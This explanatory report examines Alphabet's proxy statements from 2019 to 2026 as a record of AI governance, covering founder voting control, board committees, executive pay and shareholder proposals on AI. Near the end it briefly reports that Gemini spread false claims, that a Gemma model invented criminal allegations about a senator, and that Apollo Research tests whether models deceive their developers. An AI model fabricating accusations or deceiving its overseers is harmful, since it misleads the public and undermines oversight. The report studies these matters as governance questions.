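# Alphabet's annual proxy statements, 2019–2026, as a record of AI governance

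## What is a proxy statement, and who decides the votes at Alphabet?

Alphabet Inc. is the Nasdaq-listed parent company of Google and of Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini AI models. Every June it holds a meeting at which shareholders elect the directors and vote on other business. Most shareholders vote beforehand by proxy, which means they authorise someone else to cast their votes as they instruct. Before a US public company may ask for that authority, it must give shareholders a proxy statement, which describes the items on the ballot and the people who run the company. It must also file the statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, as form type DEF 14A, short for a definitive proxy statement under section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

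Alphabet publishes its proxy statement each April, and the eight from 2019 to 2026 cover the years in which AI moved to the centre of its business. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2019), the chair of the board, the computer scientist John Hennessy, mentioned AI twice in a letter mostly about workplace culture, sustainability and online content. In his letter in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), he mentioned it in each of the first five of seven paragraphs. The statements bear on AI governance because the board answers to whoever holds the votes, and the company has to disclose in them who those holders are.

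### What the document has to contain

SEC rules determine most of what a proxy statement contains. The company must identify its nominees for the board, explain how the board oversees risk, itemise what top executives earn, list the auditor's fees and name every holder of more than 5% of a class of voting stock. It must also disclose its dealings with insiders. In the 2026 statement, for example, Alphabet disclosed that it charged a company affiliated with Google co-founder Sergey Brin about $8.4 million for airfield hangar space between January 2025 and March 2026.

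The rest of the proxy statement, including the chair's letter, the business highlights and the board's replies to shareholder proposals, is written to win votes. SEC rules forbid materially misleading statements in it, but the company chooses what to praise and what to leave out. Near the front of the 2026 statement, Alphabet classes its statements about AI investment, goals and commitments as forward-looking and accepts no general duty to update them. It also says that the content of any website or report it mentions is not part of the filing. So when the board answers a proposal by pointing to Google's AI Principles, it is citing a document that the company can rewrite at any time.

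### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Under SEC Rule 14a-8, a company must print a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its own proxy statement, at its own expense. The shareholder must have held $2,000 of voting stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. A shareholder may submit one proposal per meeting, and it can't exceed 500 words, including the supporting argument. The deadline for Alphabet's 2027 meeting is 25 December 2026. The board prints its opposing statement directly after the proposal. Most proposals are requests, so the directors could lawfully ignore them even if they won a majority.

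A company can leave out a proposal only on grounds listed in the rule. For example, it can argue that the proposal concerns ordinary business that management should handle, that the company has already done most of what the shareholder asks, or that the idea won too little support in earlier votes. For decades, companies making such arguments asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action letter", an assurance that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. The staff published these letters, so outsiders could see which proposals a company had fought and how the staff had judged each dispute.

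That changed in 2025. In February SEC staff withdrew 2021 guidance that had protected many proposals on broad social questions from exclusion. In November the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance announced that it would stop giving substantive answers to most exclusion requests for the season ending in September 2026. A company still had to notify the SEC and the proponent, but it could obtain a letter of no objection by stating that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out. A proponent who disagreed could go to court.

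This makes the 2026 ballot harder to interpret than earlier ones. Alphabet printed 12 shareholder proposals in 2025 and 10 in 2026. Shareholders may have submitted fewer proposals or withdrawn some after private settlements, or Alphabet may have omitted some without any regulator examining the omissions. The printed statement would look the same in all three cases, so a subject's absence from the 2026 ballot is only weak evidence that no shareholder raised it.

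A proposal's vote depends heavily on whether it is printed in the proxy statement. Shareholders can also present proposals at the meeting itself, but these have won few votes. People who vote in advance cannot give instructions on an item they have never seen, and the executives who hold their proxies may then vote as they like. One such proposal won 139 votes, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2019), the notice in which the company reports the results of its meeting. Another won 8,959, according to Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023). A third, on building AI apps into the Android operating system, won 342 votes against 12.5 billion, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025).

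Printed proposals do better, but they still lose. The board recommended voting against all 13 in 2019 and all 10 in 2026, and every one failed. The counting rules slightly help the board, since an abstention has the effect of a vote against and a signed proxy card without instructions follows the board's recommendations, but these rules matter much less than the share structure.

### Three classes of share

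Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares trade as GOOGL and carry one vote each. Class B shares are not publicly traded, belong almost entirely to insiders and carry ten votes each. Class C shares trade as GOOG and carry no votes. On 6 April 2026, the cutoff date for who could vote at that year's meeting, the voting power was divided as follows.

| Class | Shares outstanding | Votes per share | Votes | Part of all votes |
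|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,823,665,113 | 1 | 5,823,665,113 | 41.1% |
| B | 835,779,041 | 10 | 8,357,790,410 | 58.9% |
| C | 5,456,336,540 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Larry Page, Google's other co-founder, held 389,051,160 Class B shares. At ten votes each, they gave him 3.89 billion of the 14.18 billion total votes, or 27.4%. Brin held 358,939,978 Class B shares and a few Class A shares, which gave him 25.3%. Together the founders had 52.7% of the votes with 11.2% of the voting shares. Their holdings were about 6% of the company's stock when the non-voting Class C shares are included.

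A proposal passes with a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. Page and Brin together hold a majority, so when they vote the same way, all the other shareholders combined cannot outvote them. Their majority also elects the directors, including the independent ones. Neither founder has control alone, so if they disagreed, the Class A holders could decide the result.

In the spring of 2019, Page held 26.1% of the votes and Brin 25.2%. Both have since reduced their holdings, yet each now has a larger percentage of the votes. Comparing their holdings over time requires adjusting for the July 2022 stock split, in which each holder received 19 additional shares for every share held, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2022). Alphabet's balance sheet for the end of 2018 showed about 299.2 million Class A and 46.6 million Class B shares. Adjusted for the split, that is 5,985 million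 and 933 million shares, or 15.3 billion votes at one vote per Class A share and ten per Class B share. Page's 26.1% corresponds to about 400 million Class B shares, and Brin's 25.2% to about 386 million.

| Millions, adjusted for the split | 2019 (approximate) | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Page's Class B shares | 400 | 389 |
| Brin's Class B shares | 386 | 359 |
| Other holders' Class B shares | 147 | 88 |
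| Class A shares | 5,985 | 5,824 |
| All votes | 15,312 | 14,181 |
| The founders' part of the vote | 51.3% | 52.7% |

The founders' votes fell by about 5%, while everyone else's fell by about 10%. Class B shares convert one for one into Class A, usually so that the holder can sell, and each converted share loses nine votes. Alphabet has also been buying back stock, which reduces the number of Class A shares. Page and Brin could therefore increase their share of the vote without buying stock, as long as they sold more slowly than the other insiders.

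### The proposal to give each share one vote

The most persistent challenge to this arrangement is a proposal titled "Give Each Share an Equal Vote". In 2026 the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm, was the lead filer, and Mercy Investment Services, which manages money for a Catholic order, co-filed. They ask the board to take "all practicable steps in its control" towards a single class of stock with one vote per share. They recommend phasing out the current structure within seven years, or within another period that the board can justify.

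The seven-year period for retiring unequal voting rights is a recommendation from the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders. The International Corporate Governance Network would count the seven years from a company's first sale of shares to the public. Google went public in 2004, so by that standard its founders' extra votes would have ended in 2011.

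The request has barely changed, but the arguments for it have. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote*, an entry in the database of PRI, a UN-supported investor network, preserves an earlier text, evidently from the 2022 meeting. In it, the proponents cited outside authorities, such as index providers that had come to oppose multiple share classes and a proxy adviser that gave Alphabet its worst governance rating. Citing *The New York Times*, they also said that support for creating the non-voting Class C stock was only about 12.7% among Class A holders outside the company, but that insiders' votes carried it. By 2026, the proponents had added an argument about workers. Google pays its employees partly in Class C stock, which gives them a financial stake but no vote, and the proponents cited a survey in which 86% of US data workers behind AI systems worried about meeting basic financial responsibilities.

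The votes are shown below. The figures for 2019 and 2020 are adjusted for the later stock split. The 2020 figures come from Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2020), the 2022 percentage from PRI, and the 2024 figures from Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024). The 2026 result comes from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a secondary analysis of the company's filings.

| Meeting | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Abstaining (millions) | Support |
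|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,960 | 9,217 | 17 | 30.0% |
| 2020 | 3,997 | 8,624 | 14 | 31.6% |
| 2022 | – | – | – | 33.2% |
| 2023 | 3,943 | 8,867 | 22 | 30.7% |
| 2024 | 3,958 | 8,676 | 19 | 31.3% |
| 2025 | 3,834 | 8,668 | 14 | 30.6% |
| 2026 | 3,847 | 8,503 | 20 | 31.1% |

These numbers hardly change and have little room to. If every share had voted in 2026, Class A shareholders voting unanimously would have produced 41.1% of the vote.

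Investors who back the proposal for equal voting know that it will fail. Anima, an Italian asset manager, said a vote in favour would show the board what unaffiliated shareholders prefer, according to PRI's *Give each share an equal vote*, an entry that appears to be for the 2023 meeting. AllianceBernstein, an investment firm, opposed the re-election of Hennessy, the governance committee's chair, because he had not acted on years of requests for equal voting, according to its voting record, *Alphabet Inc* (2022). Every nominee the board puts forward can draw on the founders' votes, and Hennessy won comfortably.

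### The board's defence

The board replies mainly with an argument that dates from the company's listing. It quotes the founders' 2004 letter to investors, in which they promised a structure "designed for stability over long time horizons", and credits their leadership for much of Alphabet's success. The board argues that the share structure shields managers from short-term pressure and lets them take large risks that take a long time to pay off.

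The details around that core have changed with events. Page and Brin were chief executive and president when the company issued the 2019 statement, and both gave up those jobs that December. The board now presents them as directors who "continue to deeply oversee the company's strategy", with Sundar Pichai carrying on their vision as chief executive. The board once justified the structure by citing big bets in general, but by 2026 it offers "our pioneering work in AI" as its example of what the structure makes possible.

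That argument is hard to test. Alphabet has prospered under founder control, but we can't know how it would have done with equal voting. The argument also isn't a reason for the protection to have no end date, and the seven-year clause is meant to set one.

The other half of the reply concerns checks on management: an independent chair since 2018, key committees made up of independent directors, a new Risk and Compliance Committee, and a majority standard for electing directors. The board opposed the majority standard when shareholders proposed it in 2019. The proposal failed that year with about 30% support and failed again in 2020. By 2023 shareholders could vote against a nominee, where before they could only withhold support, and in 2026 the board counts the change among its "proactive enhancements". So the board does sometimes adopt what it has opposed, but its concessions so far leave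 the founders' voting majority intact. Independent directors can hold Pichai to account, but Page and Brin decide whether those directors keep their seats.

### Estimating what outside shareholders want

Alphabet reports vote totals without dividing them by class of share. Anyone who wants to know how the outside holders voted has to estimate it, and the usual formula is:

outside support = votes for ÷ (all votes counted − Class B votes)

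"All votes counted" means votes for, votes against and abstentions. It excludes broker non-votes, which are shares whose owners gave their broker no instructions on a contested item. The formula assumes that Class B holders voted all their shares against the proposal.

In their 2026 supporting statement the proponents claim that 98% of unaffiliated Class A votes backed equal voting in 2025. Alphabet had about 861 million Class B shares at the end of 2024, worth 8,610 million votes. In millions, the calculation runs:

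3,834 ÷ (12,516 − 8,610) = 3,834 ÷ 3,906 = 98.2%

The proponents' arithmetic is correct, but their assumption gives the highest figure for outside support that the count allows. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* is therefore wrong to call the method conservative. If some Class B holders didn't vote, more of the votes against came from Class A, and outside support was lower. If some Class B holders voted in favour, it was lower still.

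The formula gives impossible results of 102% for 2019 and 119% for 2020. In 2019 the Class B shares carried about 466 million votes (before the split), but votes against equal voting and abstentions together came to just under 462 million. Some Class B holders must therefore have voted yes or not voted.

For 2025 the estimate depends on Class B turnout in this way, still supposing that no Class B holder voted in favour:

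| Class B turnout in 2025 | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 95% | 88% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 85% | 74% |

Turnout cannot have been much below 85%, because the count would then include more Class A votes than there were Class A shares free to cast them. Even at the bottom of the range, about three quarters of the outside votes supported the proposal. The exact figure of 98% is less reliable. A difference of one million Class B shares changes it by a quarter of a percentage point, and the number of those shares changes through the year as holders convert them. The 98% is also a share of votes cast, and many owners did not vote, so the 3,834 million votes in favour represent roughly 66% of all Class A shares.

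Measured support among outside shareholders also depends on who counts as an insider. In *Majority of Alphabet Independent Shareholders Vote To Support A Racial Equity Audit*, the shareholder-advocacy group Open MIC excluded only the votes of directors and officers from a 2022 result, which raised support from 22.4% to 64.3%. Support for the 2026 equal-voting proposal was 95.9% excluding all Class B votes, but about 82% excluding only the votes of the 14 directors and executive officers, who held 54.3% of the total.

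The founders' votes also affect which proposals can return to the ballot. Under Rule 14a-8, as the SEC amended it in 2020, a company may leave out a proposal on a subject that shareholders have recently voted on if support in the latest vote fell below a threshold: 5% after one vote in the past five years, 15% after two and 25% after three or more. Class B votes count towards these percentages. Based on the 2026 totals, a proposal with all Class B votes cast against it needed about 15% of the outside votes to reach the first threshold, 46% to reach the second and 77% to reach the third. The proposal for equal voting clears the highest threshold every year. An AI proposal with half of the outside votes would fall short of it, and the board could leave the proposal off the ballot after its third vote.

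## Who on the board answers for AI, and what are executives paid for?

Alphabet says that its full board of ten directors answers for AI. No committee has AI on its published list of duties. A table in the proxy statements, under the heading "Board's Role in Risk Oversight", divides the company's risks between the full board and its committees. The table did not mention AI in 2019 or in 2026.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
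|---|---|---|
| Full board | Strategy, product innovation, policy, major litigation, acquisitions, data privacy and cybersecurity | The same, word for word |
| Audit Committee | Finance, legal compliance, mergers, infrastructure, security, data privacy | Finance, operations and infrastructure |
| Risk and Compliance Committee | Did not exist | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and compliance with the law |

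The full board's entry is broad enough to cover AI, since a new model counts as "product innovation" and a new AI law falls under "policy matters". The Audit Committee's entry no longer includes legal compliance, security or data privacy. Most of that work presumably went to the new Risk and Compliance Committee, but that committee's entry is so general that only the full board's entry now mentions privacy.

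Hennessy's letters as chair have changed more than the table. In Alphabet's 2019 statement he wrote that Google "has developed AI Principles to guide its work in emerging areas of technology". In Alphabet's *Notice of 2020 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2020), he discussed the principles under the heading "Ethical use of technology" and wrote that they helped to ensure that Google's use of AI was "safe, accountable, minimizes bias, and generates societal benefit". His letter in Alphabet's *Notice of 2021 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2021) was mostly about the pandemic and racial equity, and mentioned AI only in a clause about building products "ethically and responsibly".

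By 2026 the letter no longer mentioned ethics, bias or societal benefit, and referred instead to "responsible AI development". In 2019 Hennessy had described what Google was doing about AI, but now he wrote that the board was "actively engaged with management in overseeing" it. That is a stronger acceptance of responsibility, although he gave no example of an AI decision that the board had reviewed or changed.

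The 2021 letter also reported that the Audit Committee had become the Audit and Compliance Committee, with a wider charter that gave it more oversight of competition, sustainability, and "civil and human rights". The letter did not list AI among the additions, but oversight of human rights gave the committee a formal reason to look at harms such as discrimination by an AI system.

Of the executives Alphabet profiles in its 2026 proxy statement, Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, has the clearest responsibility for AI risk. He oversees the teams for responsible AI development, along with content policy, government affairs and legal compliance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is not on the list of executive officers, so shareholders cannot learn his duties or pay from it.

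### A committee that came out of an antitrust suit

In October 2025 the board created the Risk and Compliance Committee. In his 2026 letter, Hennessy presents it as a sign of the board's "commitment to robust oversight" and links it to the issues generative AI raises. He does not mention that Alphabet had agreed to create the committee to settle a lawsuit.

Two public pension funds, from Detroit and Bucks County, sued Alphabet's directors and several current and former executives in December 2021. The suit was a derivative action, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and the company receives any benefit. The funds alleged that the defendants had pursued anticompetitive practices in search, advertising technology and Android, or had failed to oversee them, exposing Alphabet to antitrust cases. The defendants denied all the allegations.

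The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* (2025) contains a summary of the settlement terms, written by lawyers for the two sides. The board "shall create a new Risk and Compliance Committee", with a management council to assist it. Alphabet must also spend at least $500 million on compliance over up to ten years and maintain a policy on Google Chat. None of the terms in the summary concerns AI. The parties agreed on the substance in March 2025. The judge gave preliminary approval in July and scheduled the final hearing for 30 September, shortly before the committee was formed.

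*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests instead that a shareholder proposal on AI oversight led the company to set up the committee. This cannot be right, because the proposal criticises charters that the board adopted in October 2025, seven months after the parties agreed on the terms.

The committee has wide powers on paper. It reviews the company's main risks and what management is doing about them, evaluates Alphabet's positions on legislation and litigation, and can recommend the appointment of risk executives. It can also investigate any matter it thinks necessary, with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees. These powers would easily cover a serious AI incident.

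Its three members are independent directors who also make up the Audit Committee. Roger Ferguson, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, chairs both. Marty Chávez was chief financial officer of the bank Goldman Sachs and has a master's degree in computer science. Robin Washington is president and chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce, and chairs the committee that sets Alphabet's executive pay.

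The Risk and Compliance Committee met only once in 2025, but it had existed for less than three months. Its overlap with the Audit Committee matters more. Hennessy promised a "specialized focus" on regulatory and operational risk, but the same three directors now serve on both committees, and the Audit Committee already met 13 times in 2025. Their backgrounds are mainly in finance. Hennessy, who won the Turing Award in computing, and Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry whose laboratory uses AI to design enzymes, sit on the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee instead.

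### The requests for formal oversight

Shareholders had been asking for this kind of committee for years, though with a different emphasis. They proposed a societal risk oversight committee in 2019 and a human rights risk oversight committee in 2020. In 2020 and 2021 they also proposed that the board nominate a director with expertise in human or civil rights. The board opposed all of these proposals. It met part of the demand by adding civil and human rights to the Audit Committee's charter, without a new committee or a new director.

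Alphabet then reversed that step, according to the proponents of Proposal 12 in 2026. The Shareholder Association for Research & Education filed the proposal on behalf of the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, with several co-filers. They say Alphabet amended the charters of both committees in October 2025 "to remove oversight of civil and human rights". The board does not dispute this in its reply, and Alphabet's summary of the committees' duties in the same document does not include civil or human rights.

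Proposal 12 asks the board to add AI oversight to the Audit Committee's charter. The committee would oversee the responsible development and deployment of AI, including risks to the human rights of users and others, and would discuss significant matters with the full board. The proponents point out that Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast have each given at least one board committee responsibility for AI or its risks. They also quote Alphabet's warning to investors that its AI work may lead to discrimination, inaccuracies, privacy problems and legal liability.

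One of their arguments is weak. They cite a recent derivative settlement to show what "unaddressed vulnerabilities in AI governance systems" can cost, but if they mean the settlement that produced the Risk and Compliance Committee, that case was about antitrust.

The board replies that AI is too important for "just a single committee". It says the whole board regularly discusses AI strategy and is ultimately responsible for AI's human rights risks. Committees help where their work touches on AI: the Risk and Compliance Committee considers AI risks "as needed", the Audit Committee oversees infrastructure, and the compensation committee deals with AI talent. The board adds that broad charters let the committees stay "nimble and flexible" as risks change, and that its directors have enough expertise not to need "prescriptive mandates".

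The first point has some merit. Alphabet's capital spending reached $91.4 billion in 2025, much of it for AI, and it would be strange for a board to leave a subject of that size to three directors. But the proposal wouldn't do that, since the committee would have to bring significant matters to the full board. The full board also includes Pichai, who runs the AI strategy, and the two founders. A committee of independent directors could examine that strategy without them present.

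The argument from flexibility is even weaker. A charter can name AI and keep its general wording, as the earlier charter did when it listed civil and human rights alongside broad compliance duties. Naming a subject also gives shareholders a way to judge whether the directors oversaw it. Under the "as needed" wording, the committee could go a year without discussing AI and still meet its charter's requirements. The board met eight times in 2025, but did not say in its reply how much of that time it spent on AI risk rather than AI strategy.

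The proposal nevertheless won little support from outside shareholders. It received 461 million votes, or 3.73%, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates outside support at 11.5%. Some investors may have accepted the board's reply. Others may have disliked the choice of committee, because the proposal would have made the Audit Committee responsible for overseeing human rights just after the board had narrowed that committee's work to finance and infrastructure. Neither explanation can be confirmed from the vote totals. Because the 3.73% vote was below the lowest threshold for resubmission, Alphabet may leave similar proposals off the ballot for up to three years.

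All ten directors won re-election at the same meeting, and the three members of the Risk and Compliance Committee each received more than 94% of the votes.

### Why Pichai's reported pay swings

Pichai receives a large stock award roughly every three years, so far in 2019, 2022 and March 2026. His reported pay looks modest in the years between. For 2025 Alphabet reported $10.9 million, made up of about $2.0 million in salary and $8.9 million in other costs, nearly all for personal security.

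SEC rules require two measures of a chief executive's pay. The reported total counts a stock award in full in the year it is granted, at its estimated value on the grant date. The second measure, "compensation actually paid", adds the year's gains or losses on stock the executive has been granted but does not yet own outright.

| Year | Reported total ($ million) | "Compensation actually paid" ($ million) |
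|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6.3 | 267.3 |
| 2022 | 226.0 | 115.8 |
| 2023 | 8.8 | 235.1 |
| 2024 | 10.8 | 215.7 |
| 2025 | 10.9 | 213.9 |
| Five years | 262.8 | 1,047.9 |

Despite its name, the second measure does not show what he received in a given year either. The stock that vested (became fully his) in 2025 was worth $336.2 million at the time.

The choice of measure also affects the pay ratio the company must publish. Alphabet's median employee earned $310,826 in 2025, and the company reports that Pichai was paid 35 times as much. Spreading the $210 million target value of his 2022 award over three years would add $70 million to his 2025 pay and raise the ratio to about 260 to 1.

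### What the stock awards reward

The March 2026 award has a target value of about $385 million, 83% more than the 2022 award. Part of it is Google Stock Units (GSUs), which vest over time. Another part is Performance Stock Units (PSUs), whose final number depends on how Alphabet's total shareholder return (the change in share price plus dividends) ranks among S&P 100 companies. Both turn into non-voting Class C shares. The rest is new and depends on two of Alphabet's smaller businesses, the driverless-car company Waymo and the drone-delivery company Wing.

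| Part of the award | Target value ($ million) | Share of total | What decides the payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSUs | 84 | 22% | Time in the job |
| PSUs, two tranches of $63 million | 126 | 33% | Rank of Alphabet's shareholder return |
| Waymo units | about 130 | 34% | Rise in Waymo's value per unit |
| Wing units | about 45 | 12% | Rise in Wing's value per unit |

The compensation committee stresses that more of the award now depends on performance. By target value, that portion rose from 60% to 78%, entirely because the committee added the Waymo and Wing units. The GSUs and PSUs have the same target values as in 2022.

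Pichai's 2022 award shows how far a payout can exceed its target. For one of the award's two PSU tranches, the committee measured Alphabet's shareholder return from 2023 to 2025. The return was 203.65%, at about the 93rd percentile of the S&P 100. Anything above the 75th percentile earned the maximum, so Pichai received 200% of the target number of shares. Including shares in place of dividends, he received 1,348,607 shares, worth about $449.5 million in February 2026. The tranche's target value had been $63 million. Doubling the number of shares explains part of the difference, and the rise in the share price explains most of the remaining factor of about 3.6.

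Other senior executives' PSUs work in a similar way. Their 2025 awards pay 50% of the target number of shares for finishing at the 25th percentile, 100% at the 50th, and 200% at the 75th or above. The payout rises linearly between those points and is zero below the 25th percentile. Over much of its range, this formula rewards risk. An executive with an even chance of finishing at the 25th or the 75th percentile would receive 125% of the target on average, compared with 100% for a certain finish at the 50th.

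The company argues that other features of executive pay discourage recklessness. Awards vest over several years, executives may not hedge against a fall in the share price, and the chief executive must own at least $35 million of Alphabet stock. In January 2025 the compensation committee reviewed the pay programmes and concluded that they were not reasonably likely to create risks with a "material adverse effect on the company", a test that does not cover harm to anyone else.

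No disclosed performance measure concerns AI safety. Alphabet states that relative shareholder return is the only financial measure it uses in executive pay, and the Waymo and Wing units depend on valuations. An AI failure would cost executives money if it hurt the share price, and a serious Waymo crash could reduce the value of Pichai's units. Executives would lose nothing under these formulas from harm that investors ignored. The committee does consider individual performance when it decides the size of an award, so safety could count informally, but shareholders cannot check whether it does. Walker, who is in charge of responsible AI development, had reported pay of $29,139,128 in 2025, the same as Ruth Porat, the president and chief investment officer.

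### The end of the bonus plan, and clawbacks

Alphabet once planned to pay executives partly for meeting non-financial goals. In his 2021 letter, Hennessy announced a bonus programme for Google's senior executives, to start in 2022 and based partly on performance against environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals. Porat, Walker and the chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, each received a bonus of $1.5 million for 2023 and $2.0 million for 2024, while Pichai received none.

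The compensation committee ended the bonus programme in February 2025 and moved each executive's $2.0 million target into PSUs. Pay that could have depended partly on ESG goals now depends only on shareholder return. The effect was probably small, since the whole bonus was about 7% of Walker's reported pay for 2024 and the ESG goals decided only part of it. But the programme was the obvious place to add an AI safety goal, and the committee has not replaced it with anything similar.

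A company can also punish failure after the fact through a clawback, a rule for recovering pay that an executive has already received. Shareholders proposed a clawback policy in 2019, and the board opposed it. Alphabet adopted one in October 2023, after the SEC had required listed companies to have them. The SEC's rule applies when a company has to correct its financial statements and finds that it overpaid executives because of the error, so it does not require a company to recover pay after a safety failure.

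### The vote on pay

Shareholders get an advisory vote on executive pay, known as say-on-pay, every three years. At the 2026 meeting, 80.75% of votes supported the pay programme, the lowest figure for any item the board put forward. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that 40.7% of outside votes were in favour and concludes that a majority of outside shareholders opposed the programme.

That figure is based on the usual assumption that all Class B shares were voted with the board, but directors and executive officers held only 92.2% of them. If the directors and officers had all voted in favour and no other Class B holder had voted, support among the remaining votes would have been about 49%. A majority against is therefore likely, but it may have been narrow. The vote also covered the whole programme, so the result does not show whether investors objected to the size of Pichai's new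 award, to the Waymo and Wing units or to something else.

The next say-on-pay vote is due in 2029. Until then, shareholders who dislike the pay programme can vote each year against the three directors who set it. On the same assumption about Class B shares, estimated outside support in 2026 was 83% for Washington, 85% for Ram Shriram and 75% for John Doerr.

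## What have shareholders asked about AI and online content, and how has the board replied?

Alphabet shareholders' requests about AI grew out of an older dispute over harmful content on YouTube and Search. In 2019 the board described AI as part of the solution. By 2026 shareholders were asking what the company would do about falsehoods its own AI models produce.

### From harmful videos to generative AI

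The New York State Common Retirement Fund and a co-filer put forward Proposal 16 in 2019, according to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. They asked for a report on how well Google enforced its content rules and what risks the company ran from disputes over election interference, free expression and hate speech. They gave examples of Google removing too much, such as wrongly blocking users' documents and filtering YouTube videos by LGBTQ creators, for which YouTube had apologised. They also gave examples of it removing too little. Researchers had found, for instance, that the man charged with the Pittsburgh synagogue shooting had linked to racist and antisemitic YouTube videos 71 times.

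Alphabet's board replied at length, mostly with figures. YouTube had removed 49,618 videos for violent extremism in the last quarter of 2018. Well over 90% of the videos uploaded in September 2018 and later removed for violent extremism had fewer than ten views. The board credited machine learning for removing videos quickly, and said staff had reviewed over two million videos by hand to train it.

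These numbers cover only what YouTube caught, so a shareholder could not tell from them how much extremist material stayed up or how often YouTube removed legitimate videos. The board admitted that its systems "do classify content incorrectly" but gave no error rate and did not estimate the risk to the company's finances. The Manhattan Institute lists support for the proposal at 6.80%, but it lists the same figure for another 2019 proposal, so one may be a copying error.

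In 2020 shareholders asked the board to study whether Google could publish, country by country, the search terms and sites it delists, downgrades or blacklists at governments' request. Google already published the number of such requests, so the list of terms and sites was the new element. Open MIC's *Alphabet Censorship Resolution 2020* (2020) reproduces the proposal, which Morningstar's *Human Rights on the Ballot at Google* (2020) lists as item 10 on the ballot. PRI's *Report on Takedown Requests* records 13.31% support for the same request as item 7, evidently at the 2021 meeting.

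Shareholders next turned to misinformation. In its *Shareholder Proposal Regarding Misinformation & Disinformation* (2021), apparently written for the 2022 ballot, the investment firm NEI Investments argued that Google needed robust policies on false information because a company with around 90% of many digital markets shapes what the public knows.

In 2023 shareholders voted on proposals about disclosures on Google's algorithms and about whether YouTube's policies matched new legislation. Generative AI reached the ballot in 2024 in a proposal on misinformation. Another proposal that year concerned AI principles and oversight, according to a list from the brokerage Futu. The table shows the main votes, and its figures for 2023 and 2024 are calculated from the totals that Alphabet reported.

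| Meeting | Subject | Reported support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Disclosures about algorithms | 17.0% | 52% |
| 2023 | YouTube policies and legislation | 17.9% | 55% |
| 2024 | Misinformation from generative AI | 17.6% | 55% |
| 2025 | Use of data in AI | 12.3% | 39% |
| 2026 | Use of data in AI | 12.2% | 38% |
| 2026 | Misinformation from generative AI | 9.3% | 29% |

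The last column again assumes that every Class B share voted against. The 2023 and 2024 estimates use the Class B share count from the end of 2024, which makes them slightly too low on that assumption. If 5% of the Class B votes were not cast, support in those two years was between 47% and 50%. Either way, about half of the outside votes backed each of the three proposals.

Support for action on AI misinformation then fell from 2,223 million votes for the 2024 proposal (Alphabet, 2024) to 1,146 million for the 2026 proposal. The wording may be part of the reason, since the 2024 proponents wanted a report and the 2026 proponent wanted an outside assessment. Investors may also have become more satisfied with Alphabet's handling of AI as its profits grew. The vote totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

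### Proposal 13 of 2026: falsehoods from Google's own models

Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, asked the board to commission a third-party assessment of "additional actions" Alphabet could take against false information, and to give shareholders a summary. *AI and Misinformation*, from the advocacy group Open MIC, quotes shareholders' main concern, which is whether Google's guidelines against harmful inaccuracies work well enough.

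Vancity began its evidence with the reach of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, which two billion people see each month. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of information, found that Gemini spread false claims nearly 17% of the time. In October 2025 Google withdrew its Gemma model from AI Studio, a tool for developers, after a US senator said that Gemma had invented serious criminal allegations about her.

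Other parts of the case are weaker. NewsGuard also found that the image generator Nano Banana Pro advanced false claims 100% of the time, but its testers had asked for them. That result measures whether the model will help someone who wants to deceive, which is a different problem from misleading a user who wants the truth. Vancity also listed a suit in Washington among those over AI falsehoods, but the plaintiff, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, objected mainly to Google's use of its journalism. The request also refers to false information on "the platform" without specifying which Google product.

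Alphabet's board replied with a list of what the company already does:

- **Red-teaming.** Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, whose members try to make models misbehave, completed over 350 exercises in 2025. The board did not say how often the models failed or what Google fixed afterwards.
- **Watermarks.** SynthID embeds an invisible marker in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It can show that a picture came from a Google model. It cannot show whether a statement is true, and it does little for someone who reads a wrong answer in an AI Overview and already knows that AI wrote it.
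- **Accuracy tests.** Google uses the FACTS Leaderboard, a set of methods published in November 2025, to measure how factual its models are. This is the measure closest to Vancity's concern, but the board gave no scores.
- **Model cards.** These documents describe how Google built a model, what it is for and how it performed in tests. They help outsiders judge a model, but they are the company's own account.
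- **Outside evaluators.** The board named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as partners. Apollo is best known for testing whether models deceive their developers, and Dreadnode for AI security. The board did not say that any of the three had examined misinformation.

All of this is relevant, and some of it is substantial, but it describes what the company was already doing, and Vancity had asked what more it could do. The board called the assessment "unnecessary" without disputing NewsGuard's figures or discussing the lawsuits. It could have argued that Google's engineers know better than an outside assessor which further steps would work, but it did not. The proposal received 9.26% of the vote. PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation* gives 9.30% because it leaves out abstentions.

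### Proposal 14 of 2026: the data used to build AI

The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative advocacy group, asked in 2025 and 2026 for an annual report on the improper use of external data in AI. The report would cover the risks to the company and the public, the steps Alphabet takes to reduce them, and how it measures whether those steps work. NLPC was concerned about personal information collected online, copyrighted works, and confidential business information that users provide.

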